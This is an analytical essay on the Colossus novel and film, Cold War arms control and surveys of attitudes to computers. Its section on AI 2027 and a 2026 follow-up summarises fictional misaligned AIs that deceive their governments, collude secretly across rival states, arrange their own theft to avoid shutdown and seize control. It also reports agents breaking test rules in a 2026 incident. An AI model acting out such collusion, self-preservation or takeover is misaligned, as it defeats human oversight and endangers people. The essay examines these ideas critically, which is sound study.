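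A computer seemed to solve the problem, since it had no politics or private life and nobody could blackmail it. But people with divided loyalties didn't always act out of greed or fear. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, also gave secrets to the Soviet Union. When his role became public in the 1990s, he explained that he had worried about what an American monopoly of the bomb might lead to, and had decided the world would be safer if both sides had the same information. Colossus asks for the link for a similar reason. Jones could not have known about Hall, but by 1966 the idea of a scientist who put peace above his country was familiar.

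### Were the two societies becoming alike?

Some scholars of the 1960s thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were gradually becoming the same kind of society, an idea called convergence theory. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1961 that communist planners were starting to use prices and bonuses while Western governments were doing more planning. John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The New Industrial State* (1967), argued that technology was the reason, because any country that wants to produce aircraft or steel on a large scale needs big organisations, long-term plans and experts to run them, whatever its official ideology. In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, presented convergence as a way to avert nuclear war.

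Soviet ideologists denounced the theory. In the United States, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington argued against it in a 1964 comparison of the two political systems. They expected both systems to change without becoming alike.

The story of Colossus and Guardian looks like convergence theory applied to machines. Two countries face the same military problem, so their engineers build nearly the same machine, and the machines turn out to have more in common with each other than with their owners. This similarity would make it easier for them to understand each other, but their cooperation would still depend on their orders, because machines that use the same methods can have different aims. Two copies of one chess program, for example, will still try to beat each other.

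Soviet computers came to resemble American ones mainly through copying. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its next family of computers on IBM's System/360. Smith's two fictional computers are alike because of spies, which is closer to what happened than the convergence theorists' account.

### The hotline

When *Colossus* appeared, Washington and Moscow already had a direct line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, because officials had to encode, transmit and translate it. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

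The hotline carried typed messages, though films usually show it as a red telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language and gave the other teleprinters that could print its alphabet. Writing left less room for misunderstanding than speaking through an interpreter on the telephone, and it gave leaders time to think before answering.

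The hotline was easy to accept because it could lower the chance of war and revealed only what each leader chose to type, so neither side had to trust the other much. In *Colossus*, however, the machines decide what to send over their link, and soon no human can follow the exchange. Nobody seems to have shown that Jones had the hotline in mind, but his readers would have known that the two governments had recently set it up for the sake of peace.

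### Real computer links

American and Soviet computers began to exchange messages regularly in the 1980s, and some of the first users were children. Malcomson (2019) describes this for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which paid for part of the work. The VelHam Project was named after Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist near the top of the Soviet weapons establishment, and David Hamburg, Carnegie's president. Officially it studied how children learn with computers, but Velikhov mainly wanted the computers, since Soviet officials saw personal computers and networks as a threat to central control.

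All the traffic went through an institute in Moscow that controlled the country's two lines to the outside, one to Helsinki and one to Vienna. Michael Cole, an American psychologist who visited in 1985, found armed men at the door and a young soldier watching the messages on a screen, with a button to stop anything he didn't like. A similar arrangement could have helped Forbin's staff, but it worked only because the line carried little enough text for a person to read. The Americans were suspicious too, and the FBI was still interviewing participants a year after a Soviet team visited in 1986.

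The children worked together in an imaginary world called the Fifth Dimension, ruled by a Wizard who answered them in their own languages and settled their quarrels. Cole was often the Wizard, but some of the children thought it might be a computer. These children imagined a kindly machine in charge of both countries and wrote to it for help with their games.

The San Francisco/Moscow Teleport, another link of the period, began in 1985 in a converted car repair shop. Links like these weakened the Soviet state's control, as its officials had feared, but only because people used them. When hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, they forgot about RELCOM, a network run by Velikhov's colleagues, and its users kept sending news abroad and between Soviet cities.

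Malcomson credits the friendships formed in these years with helping to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the country collapsed. A foundation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although Sam Nunn, one of the senators behind the American programme to secure the weapons, agreed with it. A better match for the worked example came in August 1986, when American and Soviet scientists installed earthquake sensors on Soviet soil so that outsiders could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise not to test nuclear weapons. American presidents since Eisenhower had tried to arrange this and failed. The two sides still distrusted each other, but they now had a better chance of detecting cheating.

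### The bargain in *AI 2027*

The closest present-day version of the merger story is *AI 2027* (April 2025), a narrative forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. It describes a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese AI make a deal that at least one government does not know about.

In the darker ending of AI 2027, both systems are misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. OpenBrain's Agent-5 has won the American government's trust. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, sees through Agent-5 because it would behave the same way itself. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then warns its own country's military about the other country's new weapons, and the commanders hand over more control.

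In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal under which both countries would replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both Americans and Chinese to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two systems that designed it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, unlike in the merger stories, only one of the two machines is disloyal. OpenBrain slows down and builds Safer-4, which serves its owners. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what it can get. They divide the resources of outer space roughly according to strength, so most go to the American side. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. Around 2030 the Chinese government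 falls in a bloodless coup that its own AI helped plan.

In *AI 2027*, the two AI systems design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries install them at the same pace, so neither side has to rely on trust. For example, a country that breaks the deal when 30 per cent of its equipment has been replaced would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything the other country has. Cheating becomes more dangerous as that share grows, and eventually each country's own machines would hunt down any data centre it had hidden.

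This is a harder kind of cooperation than the one in *Colossus*. Jones's machines have the same aim and only need to discover that they share it, whereas these systems have different aims and must divide up what they seek. They join forces because both would lose more by fighting than by sharing.

A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), comes even closer to a literal merger. An American system, Agent-4, expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese system, Deep-1, talks to the copy without its owners' knowledge. The two then combine in something like a company merger, with thousands of copies of each working together so that neither can betray the other.

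Later, the two misaligned systems bargain with a loyal American system, Elara-3, and get three-quarters of outer space between them, although they would probably lose a war. They can ask for so much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill. This is a form of the advantage Schelling saw in seeming more willing than the other side to risk disaster. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, said he had not previously thought carefully about two misaligned systems cooperating in circumstances like these.

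An AI could also look for allies among a rival country's people. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with their country's enemies. A note by Kokotajlo and Lifland compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and later destroyed it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar 2016 suggestion that an AI might send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that fears its rival might well accept such an offer.

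### Objections to the bargain

In the most detailed criticism, a forum post titled *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen accepts that two such systems might want to cooperate but doubts that they could. If Agent-5 is much cleverer than DeepCent-2, the weaker system can't tell whether the successor they are designing will honour the deal, like someone buying a used car from a dealer who knows much more about cars. DeepCent-2 would demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give.

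Gatlen also doubts that anyone could extract the values of two AI systems and combine them in a third, because a system's values are intertwined with the rest of its design. The attempt might take long enough for people to notice.

As a simpler alternative, Gatlen imagines a lottery. In his example, a fight would destroy both systems half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent-2 10 per cent. They could instead agree to draw lots, with Agent-5 having an 80 per cent chance of survival and DeepCent-2 a 20 per cent chance. This would double each system's chance of survival, but somebody would still have to make sure that the loser deleted itself. Gatlen says that he has limited knowledge of enforceable contracts and that his probabilities are intuitions.

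His point about unequal ability seems the strongest, especially against the darker ending. There, Agent-5 hides the true purpose of Consensus-1 from the whole American government, so it could presumably also deceive DeepCent-2, which was only slightly better than humans at the start of 2028. The chips don't prevent this, because they guarantee that Consensus-1 will run but not that it will do what DeepCent-2 expects. Even in the follow-up scenario, the three systems are not entirely sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

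Others find the idea of cooperation too vague. A reader commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* on LessWrong asked when the systems start to own their resources instead of depending on companies for them. Another replied that this happens once an AI has enough military power to keep others away. That makes sense, but it means a bargain over outer space is worth little until the machines already control a good deal on Earth.

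A more hopeful objection is that if AI can make agreements easy to verify, governments could use it to make their own. In the less grim ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments consider a treaty in December 2027 but do nothing, partly because neither trusts the technical checks to keep the other honest. Seven months later, their machines find checks that satisfy both governments. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control and make promises binding. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a plan published in July 2026 calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in AI development. One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, also worked on *AI 2027*.

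### What AI agents have done so far

By late 2026 there was evidence that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) sometimes work together in ways nobody has authorised. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how the agents had behaved and collaborated, and published its findings in August. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them earn a reward.

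Like Colossus and Guardian, these agents worked together on something their makers did not want. But they all worked for one American company on the same test, so they had much less to overcome than machines from hostile countries would. They didn't have to bargain over different goals, as the systems in *AI 2027* do, and nobody had trained them to defeat one another.

There seems to be no publicly known case of rival states' AI systems cooperating against their owners. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a government that discovered a case might keep it secret. The best-documented case so far of AI agents cooperating against their owners involves agents on the same side, and it gives little indication of what American and Chinese military systems would do if they made contact.

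Governments have begun to discuss the wider problem. Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, cited recent incidents and urged them to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. On 25 September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, which, like the hotline of 1963, is meant to connect people.

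## Rule by nuclear threat

The merged machine has no army or police of its own and almost no human supporters, yet both governments obey it. On the USC Institute for Creative Technologies page, David Pynadath reduces its method to one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." He is joking about how little intelligence a computer needs once it controls the missiles. But the rule works only if the machine can fire them, can tell whether X has obeyed, can survive X's attempts to stop it, and still has people to work for it afterwards.

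### Hostages on one side

Thomas Schelling compared mutual deterrence to the old custom of exchanging hostages, with each government holding the other's cities. Once Colossus controls both arsenals, it holds everybody in both countries hostage, but it has no cities of its own to give in return. People could threaten only the machine itself, which its makers put inside a mountain to protect it from enemies.

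Colossus's threats are easier to believe than a president's because it can destroy a town and lose very little that it needs, whereas a president would be risking his own cities.

In *Arms and Influence*, published the same year as Jones's novel, Schelling distinguished deterrence from "compellence", the use of a threat to make somebody act. A deterrent threat can stand for years, but a threat meant to compel needs a deadline, and the victim must believe that obeying in time will spare him.

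The two governments built their machines to deter attack, but the machines' first threat is meant to compel the governments to restore the broken link, and they handle it badly. Sci-fi Interfaces calls the deadline unreasonable because the Soviet technicians were already trying to comply. People have less reason to obey if they expect to be punished even while doing their best. Most of Colossus's later demands are easier to enforce because they only require people to refrain from war and sabotage. Building the new machine on Crete is an exception, since half a million people have to leave the island first.

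### Power, repairs and cables

The film's Colossus has its own reactor, so nobody can stop it by switching off a power station. But a real reactor of the period would have needed refuelling. The first nuclear submarine, the USS *Nautilus*, was refuelled about two years after it put to sea, and the belt of radiation around Colossus would kill a refuelling crew. The missile silos are easier to disable, because real American silos used mains electricity, with batteries and diesel generators in reserve, and the generators depended on fuel deliveries.

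The radiation also keeps out anyone who might replace a broken part, so the film gives Colossus spare equipment. Soon after Colossus is switched on, Cleo Markham reports that an infrared satellite lost power and that Colossus changed to a backup without losing any data. Spares eventually run out, so the lasting solution is a successor machine, which Colossus designs and people build. Until it is ready, Colossus depends on parts that nobody can reach.

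The quarrel over the link exposes another weakness, which nobody in the story exploits. Colossus could not get round the cut by itself. It must also reach its silos by cable or radio, and people could cut or jam those connections too, but they would have to do it everywhere at once. If, to use invented figures, Colossus had 1,000 missiles and saboteurs had a 99 per cent chance of isolating each one before it could fire, ten would remain on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of stopping every missile would be about 1 in 23,000. The saboteurs would face the same problem as a government planning a first strike, because Colossus could retaliate with any missiles they failed to isolate.

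Many nuclear weapons were never in silos. Sci-fi Interfaces puts the American stockpile at 31,255 weapons at its peak, two years before the film was made. Most of these were bombs, shells and short-range weapons that people carried or fired. They get little attention in the film, though a bomber crew might have been able to use one to attack the mountain. Colossus would presumably have threatened a city to prevent this.

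### Warheads and workers

Forbin's plan to fit the warheads with dummy parts avoids the problem of timing, because crews could work through the silos slowly without giving Colossus a reason to fire. But the plan could easily have failed even if nobody had been watching. After the first of the three years, about a third of the warheads would have been useless, so any missile Colossus fired as a punishment would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing to explode and exposing the plot. The other two-thirds of Colossus's warheads would still have worked.

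In the film, Colossus watches the silos through cameras. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that these cameras swivel and carry red lights, so people can see where the machine is looking. That weakens the effect of a panopticon, the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would behave all the time. Colossus regains much of this effect by letting the crews finish their sabotage before it punishes them. After that, nobody can assume that it hasn't noticed something just because it is silent.

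The cameras in the silos and at Forbin's research centre leave most of the two countries unwatched. The machine's other sensors pick up electronic signals, so they would miss people who met in a field or passed notes. Jones seems to have noticed this gap, because Colossus has human informers in the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*. Hachette's summary of the book describes constant surveillance, with members of the Sect hunting for traitors.

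The machine's dependence on workers looks like the most serious weakness, since a ruler who destroys every disobedient city will eventually have nobody to service the missiles. Jones deals with this by keeping each punishment small relative to the world's population. The destruction of Los Angeles is a terrible loss in the novel, but the city held fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people when Jones was writing, so Colossus could repeat the punishment many times. It is more careful with people who have rare skills, such as Forbin, while it needs them.

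A general strike would be a harder test, because Colossus would have to choose between giving in and killing the people it relies on. A human tyrant would probably be bluffing, because he would have nobody left to rule, but Colossus might carry out its threat. Its order is to prevent war, and there can be no war without people. The "peace of unburied death" in its broadcast would satisfy that order as completely as the peace of plenty, so the order gives it no reason to spare anyone. However, its plans to pursue knowledge would suffer if nobody were left to build its machines.

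### The case for obeying

The film's publicity, quoted by the typography site Fonts In Use, announced an age in which "peace is compulsory, freedom is forbidden". Colossus makes a better argument in its broadcast, saying that man is his own worst enemy and that it will restrain him. It expects people eventually to defend it out of self-interest.

Colossus claims to be saving millions by killing thousands, and the arithmetic is hard to fault. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and that the film's Colossus has killed 5,000. Its takeover saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of war by more than 1 in 20,000. For the novel's Colossus, which kills about two and a half million people in Los Angeles alone, the threshold is 1 in 40. Sci-fi Interfaces reaches a similar result from history, estimating that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people. It argues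 that a machine that thinks in numbers would therefore accept a million deaths to prevent another billion.

The same review objects that people got through the Cold War without such a machine, through diplomacy, public education and the judgement of Stanislav Petrov. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a gamble can be reckless even if people survive it. On any plausible estimate of the danger in 1970, the film's Colossus passes the test. If Forbin is right to refuse, it must be for a reason other than the number of deaths.

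Colossus anticipates the objection that its rule would take away people's freedom. It calls freedom an illusion and says that being ruled by a machine hurts human pride less than being "dominated by others of your species". The argument has some merit, because American and Soviet citizens already lived under leaders who could get them all killed within an hour, and nobody had asked for their consent.

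The best reply is probably in the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. By this standard, people under Colossus would be unfree however well it fed them, and by the time of *The Fall of Colossus* it has also banned art. Many people under human governments are unfree in the same way, but their rulers die, lose elections or fall to rebellions. Colossus designs its own successor, so a mistake about its intentions could never be corrected.

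The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the film's message to be the usual one, that people should keep their autonomy even if they are idiots who may start a third world war. Forbin's "Never!" supports this. But the film gives Colossus a whole speech to defend itself and Forbin only one word, so viewers have to work out the rest of his case.

### A world authority for the bomb

On 14 June 1946, twenty years before Jones's novel, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for a similar bargain to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished without exception, and the permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto in such cases. Once this system was working,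 the United States would dispose of its bombs. Baruch told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", which is close to the choice Colossus offers.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. He wanted countries to ban atomic weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months, and keep the veto. Each side had reason to fear the other's plan. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check on anyone else. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Moscow also expected the Americans and their friends to outvote it on any international body. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

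Colossus avoids the obstacle that defeated Baruch. Neither government has to trust an authority that the other might control, because both have already lost control of their machines. The merged machine favours neither country because it is accountable to nobody, and its remark about being dominated by one's own species responds to the kind of suspicion that Gromyko expressed. Baruch's authority, by contrast, would have had a human staff and dealt only with atomic energy, under rules its member governments had agreed to.

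The British philosopher Bertrand Russell went further than Baruch. In the years just after the Second World War, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, he argued that the West should press Moscow to join an international authority with a monopoly of major weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He thought the Soviet leaders would give way. This was compellence in Schelling's sense, and Russell, like Colossus, wanted to use a nuclear threat to end the danger of nuclear war. He abandoned the idea once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and by 1958 he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

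Supporters of world government knew it might become a tyranny. Albert Einstein said in *The Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945 that he feared this, but feared another war more. Hannah Arendt opposed world government in a 1957 essay on Karl Jaspers. She thought that a single power with a monopoly of force over the whole earth would be a nightmare, because no other state could check it, and that it would end all politics.

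In his October 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb", George Orwell argued that cheap weapons such as the rifle help ordinary people to resist, while expensive ones strengthen whoever already has power. He feared that the bomb would end large wars and leave behind a few giant states as stable as the slave empires of the ancient world. He had several states in mind rather than a single world government, but Colossus is an extreme case of his argument, because it controls all the missiles and nobody can build a rival weapon at home. There is no sign that Jones was answering any of these writers, but educated readers in 1966 would have known the dispute over world government.

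### Tyrant, parent or servant

Critics disagree about why Colossus behaves as it does. Some think it faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. Theory and Practice's *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a blog review, describes the computer as "Logical", neither emotional nor psychotic, and programmed only to prevent war. The film podcast The Next Reel titled its page on the film "The Machine That Did Exactly What It Was Asked". In the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Cynthia C. Scott argues that a machine that has to guarantee peace must control people, because people are the source of war.

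Colossus's treatment of people mostly supports this reading. Ellison's AM tortures its captives because it hates them, whereas Colossus kills to restore the link, to punish sabotage or to get rid of someone who might oppose it, and then stops. It is almost sociable with Forbin, and tries to correct the way he mixes a martini. Sci-fi Interfaces explains why Colossus seeks power through "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and avoid being stopped. A machine can therefore seize the world's weapons without malice or love of power.

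Still, Colossus does not follow its order as literally as these critics suggest. Firing nuclear missiles at two countries looks like war, so Colossus must have decided that only fighting between humans counts. A strictly literal machine, of the kind Norbert Wiener had warned about before Jones wrote, would at least have needed to settle what counts as war. An order to prevent war also does not explain the plan for more machines devoted to "truth and knowledge", or the ban on art in the sequel. The reading of Colossus as a servant fits well until the broadcast, but less well afterwards.

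Other critics compare Colossus to a family, but they disagree about who the parent is. Sci-fi Interfaces suggests that the machine may see itself as an adult who is right to snatch a toddler away from a busy road, even though the child screams. The review adds that a good parent would then comfort the child and explain, whereas Colossus only makes demands and kills people when they fail to meet them. Colossus acts as a guardian at the end of the third novel, so this reading is more plausible for the trilogy than for the film.

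The USC page on the film treats the computers as children, produced by post-war science, who reject their parents' quarrel and settle it in their own way, as many young people in 1970 wished to do. This reading fits the scene in which the two machines invent a language that their makers can't read, but not the broadcast in which Colossus addresses humanity like a stern father.

The critics who call Colossus a tyrant are mainly describing its methods. Sci-fi Interfaces settles on "brutal dictator" and rejects "terrorist" because Colossus has no need to hide. The USC page calls its programme totalitarian and its behaviour megalomania. A machine can rule as a tyrant to carry out an instruction, so tyranny is compatible with reading Colossus as a servant. Only megalomania implies a different motive, and there is little evidence for it, since Colossus never seems to enjoy being obeyed.

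The choice of reading matters most when deciding who is to blame. The USC page criticises the film for excusing Forbin and his colleagues, and treats the disaster as a natural result of the same faith in automation that kept the American war in Vietnam going. Pynadath, who calls Colossus a well-intentioned monster, blames the people who paid for it. He contrasts it with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which came from a space programme and had higher functions that an astronaut could shut down. Colossus's military sponsors worried more about Soviet saboteurs than about the computer.

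## What audiences saw and what surveys found

*Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which cost Universal about $2 million, failed at the box office. Universal tested it in May 1970 at a single New York cinema, with no publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, tried again in Los Angeles in August under this longer title, and brought it back to New York in October on 37 screens. Those screens took about $150,000, which was poor for so many cinemas but placed the film seventh in the national ranking. By then the trade paper *Variety* had counted total takings of $308,828.

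That figure is too low, because *Variety* tracked only some cinemas. In *AI*, a reader's letter to the *Arizona Daily Star*, Joubert (2026) remembered seeing the film in 1970 as the second half of a drive-in double bill. Nobody seems to have published a total that includes such showings.

Thirteen years later, *WarGames* was the fifth most successful film of its year in the United States and Canada. The ticket numbers below are rough estimates, calculated by dividing each film's takings by the average American ticket price that year (about $1.55 in 1970 and $3.15 in 1983).

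| | *Colossus* (1970) | *WarGames* (1983) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2 million | $12 million |
| Takings | $308,828 in the cinemas *Variety* tracked | $79.6 million in the United States and Canada, $124.6 million worldwide |
| Tickets | About 200,000 in those cinemas | About 25 million in the United States and Canada |
| Main awards | Hugo nomination | Three Oscar nominations, BAFTA award for sound |

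Even if *Variety* counted only one in ten of the tickets sold for *Colossus*, the film would have had about two million viewers, less than a tenth of the North American audience for *WarGames*. Most people who have seen a film about a computer in charge of nuclear missiles probably saw *WarGames*, in which the computer has no foreign partner and learns that nuclear war cannot be won.

### Selling the film

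Universal had reason to expect the film to do better. Greg Kulon, writing in *Infinity* magazine, thinks the success of *2001: A Space Odyssey* probably prompted the studio to buy the rights to Jones's novel. But the studio then made choices that kept the film obscure. Charlton Heston and Gregory Peck were considered early on for the part of Forbin, but the producer, Stanley Chase, insisted on someone less well known and cast Hans Gudegast, a German-born television actor. The Universal executive Lew Wasserman told Gudegast that nobody with a German name would star in an American film, so Gudegast changed his name to Eric Braeden. The studio also dropped *Colossus* from the title at first, fearing that people would expect a muscleman epic like *Hercules*.

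According to *Variety*, Universal planned to sell the film as "science-fact". Real computers on the set would have suited that plan, and the usual story is that Control Data lent them free of charge in return for displaying its name on every piece. Supposedly, seven gas heaters and five dehumidifiers kept the equipment dry, security guards watched it overnight, and the crew couldn't smoke or drink coffee nearby. These details are unusually exact, but people usually repeat them without giving a source. Control Data had a motive, since few films then gave a computer so much screen time. But the $4.8 million figure and the terms of the loan remain unconfirmed, and TCM's rival claim about the studio's payroll computer has no better support.

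### Critics and fans

Reviewers gave both the book and the film moderate praise. Kirkus Reviews said the novel handled a big subject "with precision and assurance". Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* found the film funny and intelligent, though not as good as *Dr. Strangelove*, and recommended it to people who wanted to go to the cinema and had "nothing special in mind". Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* rated it above average but thought the ending was weak.

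Science-fiction fans thought more of the film and nominated it for a Hugo award in 1971, but the voters chose not to give a prize for drama that year. In 1979 Chase received a certificate of merit at the Saturn Awards, which honour science fiction, fantasy and horror. A year later *Cinefantastique*, a magazine for enthusiasts, ranked the film second in its list of the best of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*.

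The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation adapted the novel into a radio play in 1972. Television must also have enlarged the film's audience, since American stations in the 1970s often showed films a few years old in the evening, but no viewing figures seem to have been published. In a blog post, *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970*, Jim (2026) could not remember ever seeing the film on television or hearing people discuss it alongside the famous films of the period. The film was released on video in 1988 at $59.99 a copy, a price more likely to attract rental shops than ordinary viewers.

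The film had a small general audience but a loyal following among enthusiasts. It can't have had much influence on public opinion in the 1970s unless those enthusiasts passed the idea on in their own films, books or research.

### What people told pollsters

Fear of thinking machines predates Jones's novel. In 1963, three years before it appeared, Robert Lee put a list of statements about "electronic brain machines" to about 3,000 American adults. He analysed which answers tended to go together and found two separate attitudes, publishing the results in 1970. According to *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983), people regarded computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines".

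The first attitude included the belief that computers would speed up science and improve ordinary life. The second included the belief that computers could think as people do and might one day run people's lives. The two were largely independent, so a person could expect great benefits from computers and also find them alarming. In Jones's novel, the President sees the computer only as a useful tool, while Forbin holds both attitudes.

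Lee therefore did ask about something close to loss of control, though his survey statements don't seem to have mentioned nuclear weapons. Jones could not have caused the awe that Lee measured, but he may have been writing for readers who already felt it, like those the newspaper quoted by Ascher had tried to reassure in 1961.

The next large survey came in 1971, the year after the film. The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented the computing profession, and *Time* magazine surveyed about a thousand American adults by telephone. A short 1972 report in the magazine *Computer*, which probably describes this survey, gives the general result in its title, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*.

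Some of the percentages survive in a later comparison. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reported on a questionnaire that 843 people in the United States and Germany answered for the magazine *Creative Computing* between February and July 1975. Three of the questions resembled ones from 1971. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Statement | Adults, 1971 | Adults, 1975 | Young people, 1975 |
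|---|---|---|---|
| A person cannot escape the influence of computers | About 92 | 92 | 67 |
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 54 | 37 | 40 |
| Storing credit ratings is a worthwhile use of computers | 75 | 64 | 64 |

Creative Computing welcomed the fall from 54 to 37 per cent as a positive shift, but it may not show that adults had become less afraid, because the two surveys sampled quite different groups. The 1971 survey was meant to represent the whole country. The 1975 one included only 300 adults, some of them German, and about a third of all its respondents had training or experience in using computers. Such people may always have been less worried. Ahl also appears to have given the adults' share of the sample as the young people's. He wrote that 36 per cent of respondents were young people or students, but his table lists 543 young people out of 843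 respondents.

Ahl asks in his introduction whether people thought of the computer as a "slave or dictator", but none of Creative Computing's 17 questions let them answer "dictator". The four under the heading of threats to society were about the computer's inescapable influence, its effect on elections, dehumanisation and loneliness. None of the 17 mentioned weapons or a machine that disobeys, and neither did the three questions that Ahl compared with 1971.

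Other surveys of the time also asked about everyday matters. A study by the Government of Canada (1972) examined Canadians' attitudes to computers and whether they would accept computer services in their homes. By 1980, the pollster Louis Harris had found that 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved life and slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*. An insurance company helped pay for his survey.

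These answers suggest that people worried mainly about the computers they dealt with, which sent them bills and kept records on them. That is plausible, but the answers partly reflect the questions, which gave people no chance to mention worries about missiles and computers. La Porte and Metlay (1973), in *They Watch and Wonder*, a report on a survey of Californians, complained that almost nothing was known about public attitudes to technology in general. The Australian survey of 1983 did find unease about the control that computers might have over people's lives, alongside fears for jobs. Its report suggested that attitudes might have worsened since Lee's day, but Australians may instead have had different worries from Americans all along.

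More recently, in experiments on automatic nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz directly asked people how likely an accidental launch was. Nobody seems to have asked the public that question in 1971.

### Why the surveys can't show a cause

Even if the 1971 survey had asked about a computer seizing control, and many people had said they feared it, this would not have shown that films or novels had frightened them. The interviewers would also have needed to know what each person had watched and read, and preferably what that person had thought beforehand, because people who already distrust machines may choose stories about dangerous ones. Real events, such as the false alarm caused by the moon in 1960, could also have both worried the public and given writers their ideas.

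Too few people saw *Colossus* for an ordinary opinion poll to have detected its effect, even if it had changed every viewer's mind. The United States had roughly 135 million adults in 1970. If 200,000 of them had seen the film, a random sample of 1,000 would have included one or two. With the more generous guess of two million viewers, it would have included about 15. Changing all of their minds would have moved the result by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the normal margin of error of about 3 points either way for a sample of that size.

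The case is different for science fiction as a whole, because nearly everyone has seen some. But that makes it hard to find a comparison group of people who have seen none.

### An experiment with killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to avoid some of these problems with an experiment about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They published it as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) and summarised it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and newspapers often illustrate the debate with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare people.

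Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about their attitudes to autonomous weapons. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series people had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would be thinking of fictional robots when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them last. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

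The phrase made no significant difference. Carpenter's earlier survey had also found that support for a ban did not depend on whether the question named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or used a neutral description. Answering the film questions first made no significant difference across the whole sample either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons, and being reminded of the films strengthened opposition only among the heaviest viewers.

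When people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans dislike autonomous weapons because of the weapons themselves, and that popular culture may have little effect on people's views on foreign policy.

The first half of that conclusion, that campaigners did not create the public's dislike by choosing a frightening name, is well supported. The second half goes further than the experiment allows, because Young and Carpenter could randomly assign who was reminded of films but not who had watched them. Both groups had grown up with the same films. If *The Terminator* had frightened all of them years earlier, a list of titles might have had no further effect, and the experiment would have produced the same result. People also do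 not always know where their opinions come from. Someone who says that a machine has no conscience may have reached this view independently or learned it from a film they have forgotten.

The finding about heavy viewers is also open to doubt. They may oppose autonomous weapons because of what they have watched, or because people who watch many such films also read more about technology. The order of the questions was random, so the stronger reaction after a reminder suggests that the films play some part. But that result comes from a small part of the sample and could more easily be due to chance.

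Small effects could also have escaped notice. With 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Yet a 4-point shift among American adults would be about ten million people.

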